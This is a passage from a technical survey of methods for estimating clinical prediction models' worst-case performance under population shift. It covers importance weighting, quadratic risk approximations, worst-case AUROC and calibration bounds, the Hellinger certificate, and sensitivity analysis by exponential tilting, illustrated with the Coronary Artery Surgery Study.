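When some weights are large, the estimate depends on a few patients. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) links the chi-squared divergence to the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients who would give similar precision. A common formula divides the actual number of patients by one plus the divergence. In the testing example, 10,000 healthy patients have an effective sample size of about 7,900. If a normally distributed covariate such as age shifts by three standard deviations, the effective sample size of 10,000 patients falls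 to about one.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the sample needed for an accurate estimate grows roughly exponentially with the KL divergence. The divergences from separate mechanisms add up, so the required sample can grow very quickly when many mechanisms change at once.

### The second-order approximation

Thams and colleagues avoid weights by approximating the risk near the source population with a quadratic curve:

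$$R_\delta\approx R_S+g\,\delta+\tfrac12 h\,\delta^2$$

The gradient $g$ is the rate at which risk starts to change as δ moves away from zero, and the curvature $h$ describes how that rate itself changes. For a single δ added to the log-odds of a test,

$$g=\mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,O\mid Z)],\qquad h=\mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,(O-p)^2\mid Z)]$$

where $p$ is the source probability of a test given $Z$. The formula for $g$ has a simple explanation. Among patients with the same $Z$, a small δ raises the testing rate by about $p(1-p)\delta$. Each additional test changes the expected loss by the difference between tested and untested patients. Multiplying $p(1-p)$ by that difference gives the covariance between loss and testing.

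To estimate both quantities, the analyst fits one regression that predicts the loss from $Z$ and another that predicts test orders from $Z$. Multiplying the two regressions' errors and averaging the products gives $g$. Doing the same with the test-order errors squared gives $h$. The same source data can be used for every δ.

In the simulated population, $g$ is −0.024 and $h$ is 0.074 for the error rate. The next table compares the approximation with the exact answer.

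| δ | Healthy tested | Sick tested | Exact error rate | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1% | 5% | 48% | 94% |
| −2 | 5% | 27% | 39% | 45% |
| −1 | 12% | 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 0 | 27% | 73% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 26% | 27% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% | 31% | 35% |

The quadratic approximation is good for small shifts but useless at δ = −4, because it can't level off near 50% as the exact error rate does when testing disappears.

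In return, the approximation is much less noisy for large shifts in continuous variables. Suppose the "loss" is the value of a standard normal covariate whose mean shifts by three standard deviations, so the correct answer is 3. With 10,000 patients, the standard error is about 5.5 for the weighted estimate and 0.19 for the approximation, which happens to be exact on average here.

Thams and colleagues prove that, for a shift in one mechanism, the approximation error is at most half the squared size of the shift times the largest change in curvature on the way from the source to the shifted population. The approximation is exact if the curvature stays constant, as it does for squared error when the mean of a covariate shifts in a fully linear system. The bound is loose when a model's errors at one covariate value are only weakly related to its errors at another. It is also hard to use as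 a check because it depends on the curvature in populations for which there are no data.

### Searching for the worst shift

With several parameters, $g$ becomes a vector and $h$ a matrix $H$. The analyst looks for the shift that most increases the approximate risk within a radius λ:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\lambda}\ g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

This surface can have several peaks, but finding its highest point is a long-studied problem, called the "trust-region problem", that efficient algorithms can solve. The limit can also be an ellipse, which allows larger changes in some mechanisms than in others. Maximising the weighted estimate, by contrast, is NP-hard in general, so a standard solver may stop at a lower peak.

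In the laboratory simulation, the researchers varied one shift parameter, δ, between −2 and 2 and measured the model's cross-entropy. A small increase in testing slightly improved performance, a large increase worsened it, and a decrease worsened it more than an increase of the same size. The approximation correctly identified the worst shift.

A related simulation, in which patients also differed in age, compared this kind of model with one that used only age and so couldn't be affected by changes in testing. The full model had the lower worst-case loss for δ between −1.5 and 1.5, and the age-only model was better only after a substantial fall in testing. Limiting the shifts considered can therefore keep a developer from discarding useful predictors to guard against an unlikely change.

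### The face-image experiment

A shift with a single parameter δ is an easy test. For a harder one, Thams and colleagues used artificial face images with attributes such as baldness, glasses and lipstick, and a classifier that predicts gender. They could generate new images after any shift in the attributes, so they knew the classifier's true accuracy. The shifts had 31 parameters and were limited to a radius of 2. They repeated the search on 100 validation sets of 1,000 images each.

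The classifier was 91.2% accurate before any shift. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points under the shifts found with the approximation, and by 2.2 points under those found by maximising the weighted loss. The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96% of the runs. It took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for weighting.

In a typical run, the worst shift the search found raised the share of older women who are bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92% to 87%. It reduced the model's performance more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size, so random checks would probably miss it.

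The researchers then increased the radius. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

| Radius | Approximation's shift: true | Approximation's shift: approximate estimate | Approximation's shift: weighted estimate | Weighted search's shift: true | Weighted search's shift: weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 88.9 | 82.1 |
| 6 | 73.6 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 74.6 | 46.3 |
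| 10 | 64.8 | 46.6 | 62.5 | 59.6 | 13.0 |

At a radius of 10, the weighted search predicts an accuracy of 13.0% for a population where the classifier is 59.6% accurate, so it overstates the drop in accuracy by 47 points. The approximation overstates the drop by 18 points for the shift it finds. The most reliable procedure is to find the shift with the approximation and then estimate its effect by weighting, which gives an error of about 2 points.

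Even this procedure doesn't produce a strict worst-case bound. At a radius of 10 it gives an accuracy of 62.5%, but the weighted search found shifts under which the true accuracy averages 59.6%. A search can show that performance could fall at least this far, but ruling out a worse shift within the radius requires knowing that the approximation is accurate there.

### Why the weighted search exaggerates the damage

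A weighted estimate for one shift chosen in advance is unbiased if the weights are correct, but choosing the worst of many estimates introduces bias. Suppose a model's true error rate stays at 10% under each of 100 shifts, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 3 points. The highest estimate will be about 17.5% on average.

Performance estimates are also more precise for some shifts than for others. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), which is about learning from logged decisions, points out that importance weighting can estimate some candidate policies precisely and others with much more noise. A search for an extreme value tends to end up among the noisiest estimates, and there are many of these when the shift has 31 parameters.

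The weights should average 1 but may not do so in a given sample, which is another source of bias. Suppose one kind of patient makes up 1% of the source, and a shift would make it half of the population. Each such patient gets a weight of 50, and everyone else gets about 0.5. A sample of 200 would contain two of these patients on average, but suppose that by chance it contains one. The weights then average about 0.75, so even a model that is never wrong has an estimated accuracy of about 75%. A search for low accuracy can pick out such shifts.

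*The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* calls this problem propensity overfitting and proposes dividing by the total weight, which would restore the perfect model's 100%. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) describes how the same problem inflates estimates when an algorithm searches for the best treatment policy. Normalising doesn't remove the bias from picking an extreme estimate, but an analyst can remove it by searching in one half of the patients and evaluating the chosen shift in the other. Capping the largest weights makes the estimates steadier, but in one of the simulations by Thams and colleagues it moved them further from the truth.

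### What the parameters leave out

The method can change only mechanisms that the analyst can model from recorded variables. In the face-image experiment, it could make baldness more common but couldn't change how a bald person's photograph looks. A hospital could likewise study the effect of having more X-ray patients with pacemakers, but not the effect of a new scanner on the images. As with mutable variables, a change in test ordering represents a new policy only if the records include the reasons clinicians order tests.

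A narrow set can also give false reassurance. In the last round of the laboratory example, the worst-case accuracy was 69% when overall testing could fall from 50% to 30%, assuming the same change in log-odds for everyone. Suppose a hospital instead kept testing 27% of healthy patients but tested only 33% of sick ones. Its overall testing rate would also be 30%, but the model's accuracy would be 56%. Requiring the same change for everyone makes the worst case look realistic, but it also excludes this hospital. Thams and colleagues acknowledge that a worst case can be misleadingly optimistic if the specified shifts miss important real changes.

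A radius also allows every mechanism to change at once. The typical worst shift for the face images altered all 31 parameters, most of them slightly. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which also represents differences between populations as changes in log-odds, assumes that only a few mechanisms differ in any new population. If hospitals differ in this way, a limit on the number of changed mechanisms would be more realistic than a radius, but the efficient search would no longer apply directly.

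### Later work on bounded changes

In *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025) use data to set the limits on the parameters. They write each uncertain mechanism as an equation, fit it separately in subsets such as different cities, and let each coefficient range between the lowest and highest fitted values. An optimiser then finds the worst combination of coefficients. This method doesn't rely on an approximation around the source, so it can handle larger shifts. In their experiments it was more accurate than distance-based methods, especially when the mechanisms could vary widely. But they evaluate treatment policies, not prediction models, and they assume that the analyst knows the direct causes of every uncertain variable. The method also doesn't cover a hospital whose coefficients fall outside the range fitted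 in the observed subsets.

Other methods train models to withstand bounded shifts. Anchor regression, an earlier method for linear models, penalises differences in average error between source populations. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) proves that its training objective equals the worst-case squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts run in the same directions as the differences between the source populations, and a parameter γ limits their size. *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients* (2023) similarly shows that the worst-case risk is a weighted combination of ordinary risks for a broader class of models.

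In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. For predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, a version based on decision trees reduced squared error by about 1% in four databases and 3% in the most dissimilar one, a Chinese children's hospital. These gains are small, but in some databases a model trained only on local data would have needed about twice as many patients to match them. The gains depend on choosing γ well, and the usual procedure of holding out one database at a time gave values that were too small for the most dissimilar hospitals.

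Error also varied between the databases by much more than the method reduced it. The theory assumes that outcomes are equally noisy in every database, but Londschien and colleagues found that they were not. A worst-case bound that allows only for shifts in averages would not account for differences in noise, however large its radius.

Knowing the direction of a shift can make a bound much less pessimistic. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyses shifts of known direction but unknown size, and finds that guarding against every population within the same distance can hurt performance when the actual shift is far from the worst one. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies the case where the direction is known only approximately, so data from the source populations may determine the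 worst-case risk only to within a range.

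## Worst-case AUROC and other measures that are not simple averages

The methods described so far find the highest average loss, and each patient contributes one loss to that average. AUROC has no loss for a single patient. It compares a patient who has the outcome (a case) with one who doesn't (a non-case). Let $u_i$ be the weight of case $i$ among the target's cases and $v_j$ the weight of non-case $j$ among its non-cases, so that each set of weights adds up to 1. Then

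$$\text{AUROC}=\sum_i\sum_j u_i\,v_j\,\phi_{ij}$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is 1 if the case has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Making older patients more common changes both sets of weights, so the reweighting enters twice and the dual formulas for average loss no longer apply.

Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula. If a hospital has twice as many cases but the same mix of cases and of non-cases, its AUROC is the same. The predictive values do change, as Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz (2020), in *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests*, explain. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome:

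$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\pi\,\text{sens}}{\pi\,\text{sens}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{spec})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the prevalence, sensitivity is the share of cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it doesn't flag. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, PPV is 47% at a prevalence of 10% but 14% at a prevalence of 2%.

AUROC changes when the mix of patients among the cases or among the non-cases changes. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, by van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, lists the patient population, the standard of care and predictor definitions among the influences on a model's discrimination at a new site.

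### When only the cases differ

Suppose a new hospital sees sepsis at an earlier stage, but its patients without sepsis resemble those at the source. Only the weights $u_i$ change. The analyst can then work out the inner sum once for each case. It is the share of non-cases that the case outranks, called the placement value $V_i$, and

$$\text{AUROC}=\sum_i u_i V_i$$

This is again a simple average, with $1-V_i$ as the loss. (Inácio and colleagues define the placement value as the share of non-cases who score higher than the case, which is $1-V_i$ here.) If the target's cases can be any fraction α of the source's cases, the worst-case AUROC is the mean of the lowest α fraction of the placement values $V_i$. This is the conditional value-at-risk from the earlier section, applied only to cases.

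Suppose ten cases have placement values of 1, 1, 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their mean, the AUROC, is 0.80. The worst half (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3) has an AUROC of 0.64, and the worst fifth (0.5 and 0.3) has 0.40.

These figures are based on a worst case in which the new hospital's cases can be selected by their scores, which is harsher than a change only in recorded characteristics. Suppose five of the ten cases come from one ward, with placement values of 1, 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5 (mean 0.87), and the other five come from a second ward with a mean of 0.73. If only the mix of wards among cases can change, the AUROC for the worst half is 0.73 instead of 0.64. With more variables, the analyst can regress the placement values on them among cases and use the debiased estimator for average loss. The confidence interval also has to allow for the sampling of non-cases, because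 every placement value depends on them.

The share α must refer to cases, not to all patients. Otherwise, among 1,000 patients with 100 cases, a subpopulation of half the patients could include only the 10 cases with the lowest placement values. Treating disease status as immutable prevents this.

*DRAUC* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same weakness in Wasserstein sets. In its example, one case has a score of 0.99 and 99 non-cases have scores of 0.01. If all 100 patients move to a score of 0.0198, the average squared distance moved is less than 0.01, and the slightest further movement reverses the ranking. Nearly all of that average comes from the single case. The paper therefore sets separate limits for cases and non-cases.

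### When cases and non-cases both differ

If both sets of weights can change, the AUROC is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the case weights when the non-case weights are fixed, and vice versa. An analyst could search for the lowest AUROC by optimizing the case weights with the non-case weights fixed, then the non-case weights with the case weights fixed, and repeating. But this search can stop at a point where changing either set alone cannot lower the AUROC further, even though changing both together would.

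The worst-case AUROC is easy to find when the only limits are separate density-ratio caps on individual cases and non-cases. The lowest-scoring cases have the lowest placement values whichever non-cases the target contains, so the worst combination compares the lowest-scoring cases with the highest-scoring non-cases. This comparison is very harsh. For a model with an AUROC of 0.80 and normally distributed scores with equal variances, the AUROC between the lower half of the cases and the upper half of the non-cases is about 0.36.

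A change in the mix of recorded groups is usually more realistic. Suppose a model gives long-stay inpatients higher scores than emergency arrivals, even though the outcome is equally common in both. The table gives the probability that a case from one group scores higher than a non-case from another.

| | Emergency non-case | Long-stay non-case |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency case | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Long-stay case | 0.96 | 0.78 |

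If the mix of cases and the mix of non-cases can change independently, the worst-case AUROC is the smallest entry, 0.42. It describes a hospital where every case is an emergency arrival and every non-case is a long-stay inpatient. In practice, admitting more emergency arrivals brings in both cases and non-cases. If the prevalence within each group stays the same, the AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}(q)=\frac{\sum_{g,h}q_g\,q_h\,\pi_g(1-\pi_h)\,A_{gh}}{p(1-p)}$$

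where $q_g$ is the share of patients in group $g$, $\pi_g$ is the prevalence in that group, $p$ is the overall prevalence and $A_{gh}$ is the entry in the table. The worst mix has about 45% emergency arrivals and an AUROC of 0.74. This is far above 0.42, but it is below the AUROC within either group, so checking each group separately would miss it.

The gap can be much larger. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that ranks patients perfectly within every group but ranks patients from different groups almost entirely by group number. With ten groups of equal size, its overall AUROC is 0.55.

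They study whether one score keeps a higher AUROC than another under every mix of groups, and prove that this question is coNP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large numbers of groups. For a few groups, an analyst can check a grid of mixes and correct for the gaps between grid points. If the group shares move in steps of $1/m$, the true minimum lies between

$$\frac{m\,\gamma_m-b}{m-1}\quad\text{and}\quad\gamma_m$$

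where $\gamma_m$ is the lowest value on the grid and $b$ is the highest value within any single group. The theorem concerns the difference between two AUROCs, but comparing a model with a constant score gives the same formula for one AUROC. In the two-group example, steps of 10% give a grid minimum of 0.74, so the true minimum is between 0.733 and 0.740. That takes 11 mixes. With 15 groups, the same steps would take nearly two million.

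Movahhedrad and colleagues tested the method on scores that predict when a language model's answers are wrong. In 239 comparisons, one score had the higher AUROC in all four question-answering tasks, but in 66 of these the other score had the higher AUROC on some mix of the tasks. Converting each score to ranks within each task removed all 66 reversals. A hospital could do the same within wards, but would lose any useful information about which wards have sicker patients. The reversals depended on how the researchers defined a correct answer. Of 62 found in one half of the data, only 13 appeared again in the other half under all three definitions.

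### Approximations from robust training

Researchers who train models for worst-case AUROC have avoided the product of weights in other ways. In *A Distributionally Robust Area Under Curve Maximization Model*, Ma and Lejeune (2020) assign one weight to each pair of a case and a non-case. This makes the objective linear in the weights, but some of the allowed weights can't come from any population of patients, so the resulting worst case is at least as pessimistic as the true one.

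Reweighting pairs instead of cases can give a much lower AUROC, as the ten cases above show. Their AUROC of 0.80 means that the model misranks 20% of pairs. If any pair can become twice as common, misranked pairs can rise to 40%, which gives an AUROC of 0.60, compared with the exact figure of 0.64 for the worst half of cases. If any pair can become five times as common, the AUROC can fall to zero, compared with 0.40 for the worst fifth of cases. There are also many pairs to consider. In the sepsis study by Subbaswamy and colleagues, the 10,000 evaluation patients, about 210 of them septic, form about two million pairs.

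Dai and colleagues avoid comparing every case with every non-case by replacing the count of misranked pairs with a squared loss, $(1-d)^2$, where $d$ is the case's score minus the non-case's. The average loss depends only on the mean and variance of the scores in each group, so it can be calculated in one pass over the patients. Finding the worst case still requires solving nested minimisations and maximisations, which no known algorithm can do, but changing their order gives a computable upper bound on the loss.

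That helps with training, but the bound is a poor guide to a finished model's AUROC. Suppose cases have an average predicted probability of 0.3 and non-cases 0.1. The squared loss is then at least 0.64 even without any shift, which guarantees only an AUROC of at least 0.36, although the model might rank every pair correctly.

### The Hellinger certificate

Weber and colleagues give a lower bound on AUROC that doesn't require a search over weights. It uses the Hellinger distance $H$, defined by

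$$H^2=1-\int\sqrt{p_S\,p_T}$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the source and target densities. The distance is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no kind of patient in common. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when only some of the target's patients are of a kind absent from the source.

The proof treats the square root of each density as a vector of length 1. The Hellinger distance determines the angle between the source and target vectors, and a small angle limits how far any average can move, given its mean and variance at the source. For AUROC, the quantity averaged is 1 for a correctly ranked pair and 0 for a misranked one. If the source AUROC is $A$ and the Hellinger distance is at most $\rho$ among cases and at most $\rho$ among non-cases, the bound simplifies to

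$$\text{AUROC}_T\ \ge\ \Big(a\sqrt{A}-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-A)}\Big)^2,\qquad a=(1-\rho^2)^2$$

provided that $a^2\ge 1-A$. For larger shifts the only guarantee is zero. The factor $1-\rho^2$ appears twice in $a$ because cases and non-cases can both shift.

| Hellinger distance in each group | Lower bound, source AUROC 0.80 | Lower bound, source AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
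| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

A distance of 0.1 corresponds to moving a normally distributed score by 0.28 standard deviations. If the cases' scores fall by that amount and the non-cases' scores rise by the same amount, an AUROC of 0.80 drops to 0.67, not far above the bound of 0.62.

The bound is much looser for subpopulations. The Hellinger distance between all ten cases in the earlier example and their worst half is 0.54. Even if the non-cases don't shift, the certificate for that distance guarantees an AUROC of only 0.10, while the actual AUROC for the worst half is 0.64. For the worst fifth, the certificate guarantees zero, while the actual AUROC is 0.40. The formula uses nothing about the model except its AUROC, so it allows for a target population in which misranked pairs become common, whichever patients they involve.

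In exchange, the certificate works for any model whose loss has a known maximum. The model can be a black box, and its predictions can change by any amount between similar patients. But the certificate's allowance for sampling error assumes independent observations, and pairs that share a patient aren't independent. An analyst with 210 septic patients and two million pairs effectively has only 210 independent pairs. At the 99% confidence level that Weber and colleagues use, the allowance for sampling error then lowers the AUROC bound by about 0.11, before any allowance for a shift.

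In their experiments, the certificate was closest to actual performance on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the bounds on both accuracy and AUROC were quite tight. The colours in the training images revealed the correct class, and the researchers then mixed in images with the colours reversed. This test nearly guarantees a close fit, because a classifier that relies on colour gets almost every original image right and almost every reversed one wrong, which is the worst case that the certificate allows for.

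Results were less favourable when Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies for image and text classifiers. The bounds on classification error always held, but there was a clear gap between them and the observed errors, partly because random changes rarely produce the worst case and partly because the Hellinger set also contains many shifts other than changes in class frequency. On a small synthetic problem, the Hellinger bound was considerably tighter than two Wasserstein certificates and barely changed with the size of the network.

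Movahhedrad and colleagues applied a version of the certificate to differences in AUROC between two scores under ten large changes in the mix of tasks. The certificate did not establish which score was better under any of the ten changes. Its narrowest interval ran from −0.72 to 0.74, while the actual difference was −0.07. The method that used the known groups identified the better score each time.

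A hospital would also have to choose the radius. Weber and colleagues note that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is difficult in general. For AUROC, the hospital would need separate distances for cases and non-cases, which it can't tell apart without outcome data.

### Measures at a fixed threshold

Hospitals act on a model's predictions by choosing a threshold, but AUROC does not depend on that threshold. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) points out that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves the AUROC the same. If every score at a new hospital were half as high, the ranking would be identical, but a hospital that flags patients above 20% would no longer flag those whose original scores were between 20% and 40%. A good worst-case AUROC therefore does not guarantee good sensitivity at the hospital's threshold.

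*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends reporting a calibration plot and a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, alongside AUROC. A measure's form determines whether the reweighting methods for average loss can bound it.

| Measure | Form | How to find the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Average over cases | Reweight cases |
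| Specificity | Average over non-cases | Reweight non-cases |
| PPV | Ratio of two averages | Test candidate values by reweighting |
| Average outcome minus average prediction | Average over all patients | Reweight once in each direction |
| Calibration slope | Coefficient of a fitted regression | No direct formula |
| Net benefit | Average over all patients | Reweight all patients |

For sensitivity, the loss is 1 for a missed case and 0 for a flagged one. If a model misses 20% of cases, the worst half of cases can include all the missed ones, so sensitivity in that half is 60%, down from 80% overall. Limiting the shift to recorded characteristics makes the drop smaller, as it does for AUROC.

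PPV rises with sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. If an analyst has a separate lower limit for each, and all three limits can occur together, putting them into the PPV formula gives the worst-case PPV. In the earlier example, PPV was 47% at a prevalence of 10%. If prevalence can fall to 5%, sensitivity to 70% and specificity to 85%, the worst-case PPV is 20%.

For sets that don't separate these three quantities, the analyst can use the fact that PPV is at least $c$ exactly when

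$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{flagged}\}\,(Y-c)\big]\ge 0$$

The left-hand side is a simple average, so the usual methods can find its lowest value, and bisection can find the largest $c$ for which the inequality holds. But a density-ratio cap on all kinds of patients is a bad choice of set here, because it limits how common a kind of patient can become but not how rare. In the example, correctly flagged cases make up 8% of patients, so a subpopulation made up of the other 92% has a PPV of zero.

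### Calibration and net benefit

A model is well calibrated if, among patients with a predicted probability of 20%, about 20% have the outcome. A change in prevalence can make a model poorly calibrated without changing its AUROC. Suppose the prevalence falls from 10% to 5%, while the mix of patients among cases and the mix among non-cases stay the same. Bayes' rule multiplies each patient's odds of the outcome by 0.47, the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old, so a prediction of 20% should now be about 11%.

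The simplest measure of calibration is the average outcome minus the average prediction, which is an ordinary average. The analyst needs both its highest and its lowest value, because a model can predict too little or too much. The observed outcome rate within a band of predictions is a ratio, like PPV. Another common measure is the sum of the absolute differences between the average outcome and the average prediction in each band, weighted by the band's size. Its worst case is the largest of several worst-case averages, one for each combination of over- and under-prediction across the bands (1,024 combinations for ten bands). The calibration slope, which measures whether predictions are too extreme or too moderate, comes from fitting a regression in the target population. Reweighting can give the slope in any one target population, but the formulas for average loss don't give its worst value.

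Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, argue that a model used under uncertain prevalence has to be well calibrated over the whole range of predictions that matter for decisions. They reweight cases and non-cases to each plausible prevalence, adjust the predictions by Bayes' rule, and average a cost-weighted score over the range of prevalences. This average is useful for choosing between models, but it can hide poor performance at one end of the range. It also measures the model's performance after the adjustment, which a hospital can make only if it knows its own prevalence.

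Net benefit credits the model for each case it flags and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. If clinicians would treat any patient with at least a probability $t$ of the outcome, it is

$$\text{NB}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{flagged}\}\Big(Y-\frac{t}{1-t}(1-Y)\Big)\Big]$$

At a treatment threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one correctly flagged case. With a prevalence of 10%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.09/9, or 0.07.

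Net benefit is an average over patients, so every method for average loss applies to it. But its lowest value can be misleading, since even a perfect model has a low net benefit where the outcome is rare. It is more useful to compare the model's net benefit with that of flagging nobody and of flagging everyone in the same population. These two differences in net benefit are also averages over patients, and they have different worst cases. In the example, flagging nobody is better than using the model at a prevalence below about 1.4%, and flagging everyone is better above about 33%. If sensitivity can fall to 70% and specificity to 85%, the model is certain to be better than both alternatives only at prevalences between about 2.3% and 24%.

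## Sensitivity analysis when outcomes differ for reasons the covariates do not show

Two patients with identical records can differ in their chance of sepsis, for example because one is frail and the hospital doesn't record frailty. If hospital B's patients are frailer than hospital A's, patients with the same recorded covariates develop sepsis more often at B, and conditional transportability fails. Reweighting A's results to match B's mix of recorded covariates gives the invented sepsis model a Brier score of 0.115 however frail B's patients are.

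Since covariate data can't reveal the size of this hidden difference, the analyst calculates the model's performance for a range of assumed sizes.

### Multiplying every patient's odds

In their 2023 paper, Steingrimsson and colleagues describe the hidden difference with an exponential tilt:

$$P_T(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\eta q(y)}\,P_S(y\mid x)}{\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{\eta q(Y)}\mid X=x\big]}$$

Here $P_S(y\mid x)$ and $P_T(y\mid x)$ are the outcome distributions among source and target patients with covariates $x$. The analyst chooses an increasing function $q$, and η is the sensitivity parameter. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Conditional transportability holds when η = 0.

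For a yes-or-no outcome with $q(y)=y$, the tilt multiplies the odds of the outcome by $e^{\eta}$ for every patient. If $g(x)$ is the probability of the outcome at the source, the probability at the target is

$$p_\eta(x)=\frac{e^{\eta}g(x)}{e^{\eta}g(x)+1-g(x)}$$

The target risk is then the expected loss at these new probabilities, averaged over the target's patients:

$$R_T(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_T\big[p_\eta(X)\,\ell(1,f(X))+(1-p_\eta(X))\,\ell(0,f(X))\big]$$

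For long-stay inpatients, the predicted and actual probabilities of sepsis at A are both 20%. The loss is 0.64 for a patient with sepsis and 0.04 for one without.

| Odds of sepsis | η | Probability at target | Expected loss | Lowest possible expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | −0.69 | 11.1% | 0.107 | 0.099 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 20% | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Doubled | 0.69 | 33.3% | 0.240 | 0.222 |

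The last column is the loss from predicting the new probability exactly. When the odds double, the loss rises by 0.080, but only 0.018 of this comes from the prediction being too low. The rest comes from the outcome being harder to predict. When the odds halve, the Brier score improves even though the model now overestimates these patients' risk. A falling Brier score therefore does not show that the model suits the new hospital better.

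The tilt also describes how patients come to be at one hospital or the other. Among patients with the same covariates, the odds of coming from the target instead of the source are $e^{\eta}$ times as high for those with the outcome as for those without. This interpretation may be easier to apply to a referral hospital, which receives patients because other doctors have noticed something that the records omit.

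### Estimating the risk for a given η

The simplest estimator is a plug-in. The analyst fits a regression for $g(x)$ on source patients, uses it to calculate each target patient's tilted probability and expected loss, and averages the expected losses. This gives the right answer in large samples only if the regression is right. Flexible machine-learning regressions are less likely to have the wrong form, but they converge slowly as the sample grows. The plug-in estimate therefore converges slowly too, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable.

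The augmented estimator adds a correction from the source patients' actual losses:

$$\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i\in S}\hat\omega(X_i)\,\frac{e^{\eta Y_i}}{e^{\eta}\hat g(X_i)+1-\hat g(X_i)}\,\big(\ell_i-\hat b(X_i)\big)$$

where $n_T$ is the number of target patients, $\hat\omega(x)$ is the estimated odds that a patient with covariates $x$ comes from the target sample, and $\hat b(x)$ is the plug-in's expected loss for such a patient. The odds reweight source patients to the target's mix, and the fraction applies the tilt.

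When η = 0, the fraction equals 1 and the estimator is doubly robust, meaning that it gives the right answer in large samples if either the outcome regression or the model for $\hat\omega$ is correct. At any other η, the outcome regression also appears in the fraction, so a correct $\hat\omega$ can no longer fully make up for a wrong outcome regression. Steingrimsson and colleagues prove that for a yes-or-no outcome the estimator still gives the right answer in large samples if the outcome regression is correct, even when the model for $\hat\omega$ is wrong.

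The augmented estimator can still remove most of the error from a wrong regression. Suppose the regression gives long-stay patients a 10% probability of sepsis at A instead of the true 20%, and the analyst doubles the odds. Their true loss is 0.240, but the plug-in estimate is 0.149. With correct weights, the augmented estimate is 0.248. The remaining error is small because it is the product of two errors, one in the expected loss and one in the fraction's denominator. For the same reason, analysts can use flexible regressions in the augmented estimator and still get valid confidence intervals if these products shrink fast enough as the sample grows.

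The paper also gives a version that restores double robustness by modelling selection into the target directly, without going through the outcome regression. The selection model must then have a fixed parametric form, so the analyst cannot use flexible methods.

Sometimes the source patients are part of the target population, as when a hospital group has outcomes from only some of its sites. Their observed losses then enter the average unchanged, and η affects only the remaining patients.

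### Choosing η from the prevalence

A value of η means little to a clinician, but each value implies a prevalence at the target, and clinicians may have a good idea of that. If the prevalence is $\mu$, the analyst solves

$$\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i\in T}p_\eta(X_i)=\mu$$

The left-hand side rises steadily with η, so there is only one solution.

At η = 0, hospital B's patient mix implies that 14% of its patients develop sepsis. Suppose the hospital's own statistics show that 20% do. Each patient's odds of sepsis must then be 1.57 times as high as at A, so η is 0.45 and the Brier score is 0.154. If the prevalence is known only to be between 10% and 20%, the Brier score is between 0.089 and 0.154.

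The prevalence must refer to the outcome as the source recorded it. If B's statistics use a broader definition of sepsis than A's, the calculation treats the difference in definitions as a difference in patients. That may be what the hospital wants if it will judge the model by its own definition, but otherwise it makes η too large.

### The coronary surgery study

Steingrimsson and colleagues illustrate the method with the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which began in 1975. Of 2,099 patients eligible for its randomised trial, 780 agreed to take part and 1,319 declined, and the study followed both groups. The source sample was 430 patients who declined randomisation and had surgery. The target sample was the trial patients assigned to surgery, for whom the researchers used only covariates. They fitted a logistic regression to predict death within ten years on half of the source patients and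 evaluated it on the other half.

Ten-year mortality in the source was 18.6%. The researchers assumed that mortality in the target was between half and double this, or 9.3% to 37.2%. The corresponding values of η ranged from −0.95 to 1.25, and the estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27.

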